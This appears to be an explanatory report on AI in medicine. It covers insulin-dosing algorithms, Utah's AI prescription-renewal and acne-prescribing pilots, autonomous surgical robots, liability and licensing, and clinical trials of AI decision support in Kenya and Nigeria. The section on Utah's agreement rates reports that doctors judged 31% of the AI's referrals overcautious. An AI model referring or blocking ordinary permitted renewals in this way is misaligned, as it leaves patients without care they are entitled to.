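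### What a scoring rubric can say about a patient's values

A rubric can include points for mentioning the patient's preferences. Some questions in Goh and colleagues' trial asked which circumstances should influence the next step, which is reasonable to mark. Marking whether a plan gives those preferences the right weight is much harder, because a written case includes no patient to ask.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% risk of another clot and take the drug from the earlier example. Sixty of them consider a bleed as bad as a clot, so they should continue. The other 40 consider a bleed three times as bad, so they should stop. If the rubric gives the point for "continue", an AI system that tells all 100 to continue gets a perfect score, even though it gives 40 of them the wrong advice. A system that asks each patient and advises all of them correctly scores 60%.

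Goh and colleagues' rubrics partly avoid this by giving credit for every reasonable option. But a doctor who names all four options for the lung nodule, for example, may then score higher than one who picks the right option for that patient. The researchers capped the marks for each question, which limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

In NOHARM, the experts rated medical harm to the patient, and one published case shows how avoiding that harm can conflict with the patient's wishes. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, referring her to an allergist and trying again only where intensive care was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and a lack of alternatives, and advised continuing slowly, with drugs to reduce the reaction. The grader found no errors in GPT-5.5's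 plan, and Wu and colleagues present Gemini's as weaker. They are probably right, since a second reaction could kill her. But a person with advanced cancer may accept a risk that her doctors would not, and neither plan, at least as shortened in the paper, includes asking her how much risk she would take.

None of these studies measured whether doctors are better than AI at finding out what a patient wants and acting on it, so the part of Parsons's argument about fitting treatment to the patient is still untested. Researchers could test it by giving doctors and AI the same simulated patient twice, changing only how much she fears bleeding, which she would reveal only if asked. The plan should change when her fear moves the threshold past her risk, but a doctor or AI system that never asked would give her the same plan both times.

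## Carrying out treatment: prescriptions, procedures and legal authority

Carrying out a treatment can mean adjusting a dose, renewing a prescription, starting a new drug or operating. Software already adjusts insulin doses all day without a doctor approving each change. In Utah, an AI system recommends whether to renew prescriptions, but doctors have had to check its early recommendations. Robots have completed parts of operations on their own, mostly on organs from dead pigs. The tasks get harder in roughly that order, but the law also limits how much of each a machine may do.

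### Adjusting a dose

Some people with type 2 diabetes eventually need insulin. The right dose varies so much that doctors start low and raise it in steps. A typical rule is to add 2 units every three days until the morning blood sugar reaches its target, and to cut the dose by 10% to 20% if blood sugar falls dangerously low. A patient who starts on 10 units and needs 24 requires seven increases, which take 21 days if somebody applies the rule on time, but 14 weeks if the dose changes only when the clinic phones every two weeks.

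*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a voice assistant that applied such rules on a smart speaker. The researchers randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the assistant or to standard care for eight weeks. The assistant asked for blood sugar readings and told patients their next dose, following instructions that clinicians had entered. Patients who used it reached the right dose in a median of 15 days. The median with standard care was more than 56 days, because at least half of those patients hadn't reached the right dose when the trial ended. Blood sugar was under control in 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant and 4 of the 16 without.

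The trial is small, and the assistant probably did better because it checked in on schedule more than because of its medical judgment. A nurse who phoned every few days and applied the same rule might do as well, but few clinics have a nurse to spare for this.

Automated insulin delivery needs even less from the patient. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm predicts the level a short time ahead, and a pump raises, lowers or stops the insulin accordingly. Most systems still need the patient to enter meals, because injected insulin works too slowly to catch up with food. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested one system in 168 people. Its users' time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, or about two and a half hours more a day, while the comparison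 group stayed at 59%. The method also helps people with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues found that HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points with it and 0.3 without.

These systems are autonomous AI in the sense used here, although their algorithms are more like a thermostat than a language model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the pump and its software as medical devices. A doctor prescribes them and chooses the starting settings. Nobody signs for the individual doses, which would be impossible with 288 glucose readings a day.

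### Renewing a prescription in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic would handle prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. A renewal lets a patient continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. The programme operates in a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state suspends certain rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product.

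Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), counts 192 drugs in the programme, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list has no controlled substances, the legal category that includes opioids and other drugs prone to abuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how a renewal works:

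1. The patient opens an account, learns that she is dealing with AI, and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity.
3. The system looks her up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
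4. An interview covers why she takes the drug, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and symptoms.
5. If her answers fit the guidelines, the system approves 30, 60 or 90 more days and sends the prescription to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from AI. Otherwise a Utah-licensed doctor takes over.

The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The woman with an HbA1c of 7.0% could renew her metformin this way, since it is on the list. She couldn't get the second drug she may need later this way, because the system isn't allowed to start a drug or change a dose.

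The agreement relaxes human supervision in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor had to review each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor would review each renewal afterwards, and from then on doctors would check 5% to 10% of renewals a month. The state has since extended the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the count of 250 now applies separately to each group of drugs, so renewals of blood pressure pills don't count towards the total for antidepressants. The office also has to approve each move to the second phase.

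Doctronic had little evidence about prescription renewals before it started doing them. Its proposal cites its own study of 500 online urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas the danger in a renewal is that something, such as the patient's kidney function, has changed unnoticed since the last visit.

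### Why the agreement rate is both 91% and 97%

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the first five months, when doctors reviewed every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports its main results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 cases.

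| | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| of which the reviewing doctor agreed | 655 (91%) |
| of which the reviewing doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 (9%) |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| of which the doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 (69%) |
| of which the doctor found it overcautious | 87 (31%) |

The 97% is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors considered appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. In the table, this means the second doctor would have approved about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals.

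The 91% is the better measure of how often a doctor agrees with the AI. The second doctors saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so they could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals, they would probably have objected to a few. Still, the 97% shows that many of the objections were over matters on which doctors differ. The State of Utah reports in *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

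Neither percentage shows that the renewals were safe. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. They also relied on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that didn't come up in the interview. And when they agreed with a renewal, they were predicting that it would be safe, before anyone could see how the patient did in the following months.

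The company has also reported no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), but this is reassuring only about common harms. The same article cites figures that the Utah public radio station KUER published in October, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Even if 600 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 200, by the statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. A drug that seriously harmed one patient in 200 at each renewal would be far too dangerous for this programme.

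The AI completed only about a quarter of the requests, far below the 72% in the data sheet. The two figures probably count different things. The 2,317 requests may include those from people who failed the identity check, wanted a drug that wasn't on the list or gave up halfway, while the data sheet covers cases in which the AI reached a recommendation.

The low volume also delays autonomy. The published drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the state counts renewals by those classes, at most two can have passed 250, because there have been fewer than 600 renewals in total. At that rate, it would take almost three years for all nine to pass 250.

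### The medical board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need changing, side effects may have appeared and the drug may no longer work. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

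The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before its launch. The reply is sound for the first phase but does not address the board's main concern, which was what happens when doctors no longer approve every renewal. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised that concern explicitly when it objected to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time.

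The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes in its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, that missing information does the most harm in long-term treatment. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled, but it doesn't reliably show that a patient's kidney function has declined, that she is pregnant, or that a specialist told her last month to stop taking the drug.

The memorandum's main defence is that ordinary renewals aren't careful either. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. The office also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah's adults have no primary care provider. Without Doctronic, they may wait weeks for an appointment or go without the drug.

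The board compares the AI with how a conscientious doctor would handle a renewal, while the office compares it with how renewals are usually handled. The office's comparison is more useful for deciding whether patients are better off, but the office admits in its memorandum that precise data on how closely doctors review renewals are limited. A trial that randomly assigned requests to Doctronic or an ordinary clinic would be a better test than counting how often Doctronic's doctors agree with its software.

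Mello raises another problem. Doctors let prescriptions run out partly to bring patients back, and they use the visit to check on other things. A patient whose pills arrive every 90 days has one less reason to come in. The limit on consecutive renewals reduces this problem if it is strict and patients don't go elsewhere.

The board's pressure changed the programme. The office decided that Doctronic must encourage patients to share their medical records, or else to accept a free video visit, but may still serve those who decline both. The office also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the programme, and later butalbital, a headache drug. It proposed that patients on anticoagulants answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, receive only a 30-day supply at first, see a doctor at about day 90 and have current laboratory values on file.

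These conditions weaken one of the memorandum's arguments for making record-sharing optional, which is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office asks for blood tests with the anticoagulants and a common diuretic, and the list also includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by a blood test. Requiring the records would have been safer for those drugs.

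### Starting a new drug

Starting treatment is riskier than continuing it, because nobody has yet examined the patient for the problem and she may never have taken the drug. In October 2026 Utah also approved a pilot that lets AI issue initial prescriptions for acne. The service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

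The pilot's limits, as the state's FAQ describes them, are much tighter than Doctronic's. The AI may diagnose only mild to moderate acne and prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects. It has to turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

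| | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | One doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Condition for moving on | 250 prescriptions in a drug group, and the state's approval | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed exclusions over hundreds of cases |
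| Second stage | Doctors review every renewal afterwards | Doctors review prescriptions afterwards, every week |
| Third stage | Doctors check 5% to 10% a month | Doctors check at least 10% a month |

At the first stage, Nolla's system needs two doctors to approve a prescription that one dermatologist could write alone. The patient avoids a visit, but the doctors save only the time it takes to examine her and write the prescription. *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported on November 4 that Utah was the first state to let AI prescribe without a doctor's visit. That is accurate, but doctors must still approve the prescriptions at this stage.

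Acne is a sensible place to start because photographs show much of what a doctor needs to see, the creams rarely do lasting damage, and the patient can tell within a few months whether they work. Antidepressants and blood thinners have none of these advantages, so success with acne would be weak evidence for extending the method to them.

Utah is expanding the programme anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the acne service was one of three health pilots approved around the same time, all of which could eventually provide care plans or drugs without human review. Another company, Expect Fitness, may assess patients and give them physical therapy exercises. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

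### Operating

With most surgical robots, the surgeon still makes every decision. In the best-known system, da Vinci, the surgeon steers the instruments from a console, and the robot scales down the surgeon's movements and filters out tremor. If the surgeon lets go, the robot stops. Hospitals that advertise "robotic surgery" nearly always mean this kind of system, which needs at least as many surgeons as surgery without a robot.

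Some robots cut tissue in patients without a surgeon steering them, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has drawn. The AquaBeam system, for example, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon marks the area on an ultrasound image, starts the jet and watches, ready to stop it. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified 49 robots by how much they do alone. Of these, 86% were at the lowest level, where the robot only assists a surgeon who stays in control. Only 6% could propose a plan and then carry it out under supervision, and none was more independent.

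The strongest evidence that a surgical robot can choose its own movements comes from Johns Hopkins University. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a system on about 17 hours of demonstrations by people operating on pig gallbladders. The system's upper layer processes camera images and produces an instruction in ordinary words, such as to clip the duct or move the left arm slightly right. The lower layer turns the instruction into movements. When a movement goes wrong, the upper layer can issue a correction.

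The researchers tested the robot on one stage of removing a gallbladder. It had to grip the organ, put three clips on the duct that drains it and three on the artery that supplies it, and cut both between the clips. They divided this into 17 tasks, and the robot completed all of them on eight gallbladders that were new to it, without anyone steering it. It was slower than an expert surgeon and corrected itself about six times per operation, for instance by trying again after missing the artery. A person had to change the instruments when the system signalled for a change.

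The eight organs came from dead pigs, so there was no bleeding, breathing or movement. A missed grab that wastes a few seconds on a dead organ can tear an artery in a living patient. The robot also skipped the stages that surgeons find hardest. Before clipping, someone has to free the duct and artery from fat and scar tissue and confirm they are the right ones, because clipping the wrong duct is the classic serious error in this operation. Afterwards, someone has to peel the gallbladder off the liver.

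Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31% (0.69 to the power of 8 is about 0.05). Human surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of 1,000 operations. To show with the same confidence that a robot does no worse, researchers would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury.

In *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) had a robot sew together the cut ends of the intestine in four living pigs. It planned its own stitches and adjusted the plan when the tissue moved. But the robot was built for that one job, and an operator approved the plans and could step in. The Hopkins system learns from demonstrations, so it could in principle learn other operations, but its tests have been further from surgery on a living patient. The first serious candidate for operating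 alone would be a robot that can work on living tissue, learn new operations, and stop a bleed that nobody demonstrated.

### Who may prescribe

American federal law allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to prescribe it. The states decide who can prescribe. Every state allows doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to do so, though supervision of the last two groups varies. States have repeatedly extended this authority to more professions. Doctronic notes in its proposal that Utah has extended it to psychologists and pharmacists, among others, to relieve its doctors.

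No state has added software to its list of authorised prescribers. Utah instead has an agreement under which Doctronic's AI may authorise prescription renewals and the state's licensing division won't take action over unlicensed practice. Pharmacists elsewhere have no such assurance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours the pilot, warns that a pharmacist who relied on an AI-generated renewal outside a pilot could break professional rules.

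A state can't waive federal law. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to act, which a new commissioner could reverse. Because of that decision, a system that renews 190 drugs hasn't had a federal review comparable to the close one an insulin pump's algorithm gets before it can be sold. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would close this gap by letting AI count as a practitioner if both the state and the FDA approve it.

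For now, Utah puts a doctor's name on every prescription. According to the FAQ, a licensed doctor approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol" that doctors set for the AI. In the third phase, with checks on only 5% to 10% of renewals, at least 90% would carry the name of a doctor who had never looked at them. The doctor would still legally be the prescriber, although the AI would be making the decision.

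### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a patient renews her anticoagulant prescription through the AI, but her kidneys have got worse since her last blood test, and she has a serious bleed. Normally she could sue the doctor who signed the prescription. Here that doctor may never have heard of her, and the company behind the software isn't a doctor. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't settled whether such a company has a doctor's responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

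The patient keeps her right to sue, because the agreement waives only the state's own enforcement. But under the agreement, the licensing division also won't discipline a doctor just for being the prescriber named on the label, provided that the doctor relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. The state says in its FAQ that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that clause.

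Doctronic's original terms of service made matters worse for patients. According to the May memorandum, they said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals, and by October it had made this a standard condition. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the acne service, forbids the company to exclude or limit its liability for harm from the AI's output. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money.

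Making the company liable for the system's mistakes is better than leaving the named doctor to carry the risk. The company chooses the model, the questions and the threshold for calling a doctor, so it is in the best position to prevent mistakes, and having to pay for them gives it a reason to do so. Insurers would also learn from the claims how dangerous the system is and could set premiums accordingly.

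The legal position is simpler in surgery for now. The surgeon who steers a robot or plans its movements is responsible for the operation, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects in the machine. A robot that chose its own movements would raise the same questions as Doctronic's AI, with a greater risk of immediate injury.

### Who gets paid

Patients pay Doctronic $4 per renewal. Many doctors earn nothing for renewing a prescription between visits, which is one reason they do it in a hurry. But if a doctor costs Doctronic $150 an hour, $4 pays for only 96 seconds of the doctor's time. Once doctors check only one renewal in ten, the fees from all ten will pay for 16 minutes on the one they check.

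So the service makes commercial sense only if the doctors become less involved, which gives the company a strong interest in reaching the later phases. It can also gain by making the AI less cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to the 31% of referrals that doctors found overcautious. If the AI approved only those additional renewals, the approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. In practice, a lower threshold would probably also approve renewals for some patients who needed a doctor. A company that pays the doctors gains by referring fewer patients, contrary to what the FAQ states.

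AI prescribing would reach more people if insurance covered it. American insurers pay for the services of licensed professionals, and Medicare has no category for an AI practitioner. Utah's officials plan to consider whether insurers should pay for an AI's services. Until insurers do, AI prescribing will mostly reach people who can pay a few dollars themselves for drugs that are cheap to renew.

### A licence for clinical AI

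In *JAMA* in May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a licensing scheme for clinical AI. Others have reached for the same model. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom TechTarget quotes, argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and need a common standard for when they are ready to practise. Utah's slides to its medical board include "physician licensure" among four possible long-term systems, and sketch it in three steps:

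- The FDA evaluates the AI's training, as medical schools and examiners do for a doctor.
- The AI goes through a "digital residency", a period of supervised practice that the state monitors.
- The state's licensing division can then discipline it like any other licence holder.

Utah's pilots already resemble the middle step, since supervision decreases as the results come in. A licence would make the arrangement permanent and define its scope. Licensing also suits language models better than medical device approval does. Device regulators ask whether a product does one stated thing safely, which works for an insulin pump but not for a system that can discuss any disease.

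An examination tests a small sample of what a doctor knows, which works because people who pass tend to be competent at the rest. The script concordance tests suggest that this doesn't hold for AI systems, so an AI system's licence would have to be based mainly on supervised practice.

A company can also replace its model overnight, whereas a doctor changes little from month to month. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without repeating the initial scrutiny. A licence that covered every later version would give little assurance, but one that expired with each update would keep patients on older and possibly less safe models. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of past cases on every new version, and to restore full human review if its decisions differ too much from the old version's.

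Regulators might also hesitate to suspend an AI system, even when they should, because doing so could leave hundreds of thousands of patients without prescription renewals on the same day. When a board suspends a doctor, only a few thousand patients need a new one. On the other hand, a bad doctor can go unnoticed for years, while a regulator can find all the patients affected by an AI system's error if the system logs every decision.

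## What happens to patients, and whether a doctor should check the AI

Most comparisons between AI and doctors measure the quality of decisions, such as whether a diagnosis was right or a treatment plan sound, and not whether patients get better. The few studies of LLMs in real clinics have found that the models improve what clinicians write down, with no clear effect on patients' health. These results bear on a dispute that began in August 2026, when four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that a doctor who checks a good AI system is likely to make the care worse.

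### A randomized trial in Kenya

Clinical officers in Kenya do much of the work that family doctors do elsewhere. They have a three-year diploma, see patients alone and often have no senior colleague to ask. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their electronic notes during the visit. When an officer finishes part of the notes, the tool shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a critical problem.

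Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem.

To find out how often the tool helps, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer may use what they learn from the AI with one patient when treating the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

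Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Family doctors from a panel of six then decided which patients had suffered a "treatment failure", which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or coming to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

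| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a better grade on their diagnosis and on their treatment plan. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied. The AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

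### Why the odds ratio and the raw rates disagree

Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.77, or 23% lower odds of failure with AI. The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and for events this rare they are almost the same as the risk. News reports differ because they used different figures. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in failures, while University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without.

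The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers. It matters because the two groups were spread very unevenly. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, while Pipeline had 90 with AI and 585 without. If patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, the raw totals partly compare clinics. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

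| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 400 (5%) | 64 of 1,600 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 32 of 1,600 (2%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 52 of 2,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) |

AI reduces failures in both clinics here, but the total is higher with AI because most of the AI patients went to the clinic with sicker patients. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. When the researchers estimated the effect for each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured AI. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

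The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer of the two, but it is too imprecise to show that AI helped. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher odds of failure. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 13% of such trials.

The trial nearly rules out a very large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a halving lies just outside the interval. A standard sample-size formula suggests that confirming a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. He probably meant a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths, for which the paper gives a figure of more than 100,000.

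### Where the benefit could have got lost

Good advice helps a patient only if the officer follows it. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool showed a red alert and considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time.

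Following the advice may then require a test or a drug that the patient doesn't get. Type 2 diabetes shows this best:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 2,904 | 2,896 |
| Classified as at risk of diabetes | 1,447 (50%) | 1,578 (54%) |
| At-risk patients tested | 74 (5.1%) | 92 (5.8%) |
| Diagnosed patients who started treatment | 24 of 32 | 25 of 33 |

In both groups, about 95% of the people at risk went untested. A better model wouldn't change that if the patient can't pay for the test or the clinic has no time to do it. Similarly, few patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment. The rate was 17% in the AI group and 24% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

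There was also little room for improvement, because 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better on their own. Penda already audited its officers' work, so the tool might help more in a worse clinic. And 14 days is far too short to measure the strokes prevented by treating diabetes or high blood pressure.

These problems make it hard to choose what to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the trade-off between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to the AI and measures that matter more to patients, such as deaths, which have many other causes. The voice assistant for insulin avoided most of these problems. It gave instructions directly to patients about a drug they already had, and blood sugar responds within weeks, so a trial with only 32 people was enough to show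 a difference.

### Better notes and better care

An earlier study at the same clinics had looked more promising. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who read a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

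Despite their different headlines, both studies found better notes but no demonstrable change in health. The published reductions imply that reviewers saw a treatment error in about 55% of visits without AI. If only 4.3% of patients were not feeling better, most of those errors must have been harmless in the short run, or gaps in the notes more than in the care. Several of the earlier study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. Two of the later trial's authors held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool.

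*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether better notes mean better care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from an LLM. A doctor at the clinic examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and graded both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia.

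The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback. Academic doctors who read the notes later preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory results were consistent with the examining doctors' view. The AI led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add negative tests for the other two conditions. It didn't help them find significantly more disease.

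A reader of notes can judge only whether they are complete and consistent, and an LLM is good at making them so. If the health worker missed a symptom, neither the LLM nor the reader would detect the omission. The doctors in Kano had seen the patients themselves. Their verdict is a reason for caution about the Kenyan quality ratings, which also came from notes. However, Kenyan clinical officers work in a different system, and the two tools had different instructions.

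### Chatbots without a clinician

Patients can also skip the clinic and ask a chatbot. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in September that AI can give them a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash as debate over medical AI*). But a chatbot's knowledge is useful only if it identifies what is wrong with the patient.

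Bean and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 members of the public written scenarios and asked them what the problem might be and where they should seek help. Those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition about a third of the time at best, no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. The same chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios.

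The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, who co-wrote the *JAMA* article, dismiss this study in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They point out that the participants weren't ill but were relaying someone else's symptoms. One scenario described the worst headache of the patient's life, but the participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". A person who really had that headache would presumably have said it was the worst of their life.

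This is a fair criticism of the study, but it also applies to the evidence that Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer. They cite the test of Google's AMIE, in which specialists rated the AI's questioning about the main complaint favourably 97% of the time and the doctors' 50%. The patients in that test were actors, so they were also describing symptoms they didn't have. The results more likely differ because AMIE leads the interview, while an ordinary chatbot mostly responds to what the user types. The Oxford study is therefore good evidence about people using general chatbots of that period, but weak evidence about AI built to take a medical history.

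The Cedars-Sinai study of online visits supports that reading, because its AI questioned real patients before recommending anything and still got slightly better ratings than the doctors. Neither that study nor the Oxford one shows whether anyone's health improved.

### The argument for AI alone

The *JAMA* article is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Its argument runs as follows:

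1. Generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting medical information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The gap will grow, because AI is improving and doctors who rely on it may lose skills.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. A doctor who corrects the AI will therefore tend to make its decisions worse.
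3. So AI alone will probably give the best care for these tasks. The authors expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

This claim is narrower than the claim that AI will replace doctors. The authors accept that robots can't yet perform operations, deliver babies or carry out colonoscopies on their own. They call their conclusion "unsettling", according to epocrates, but think it probable.

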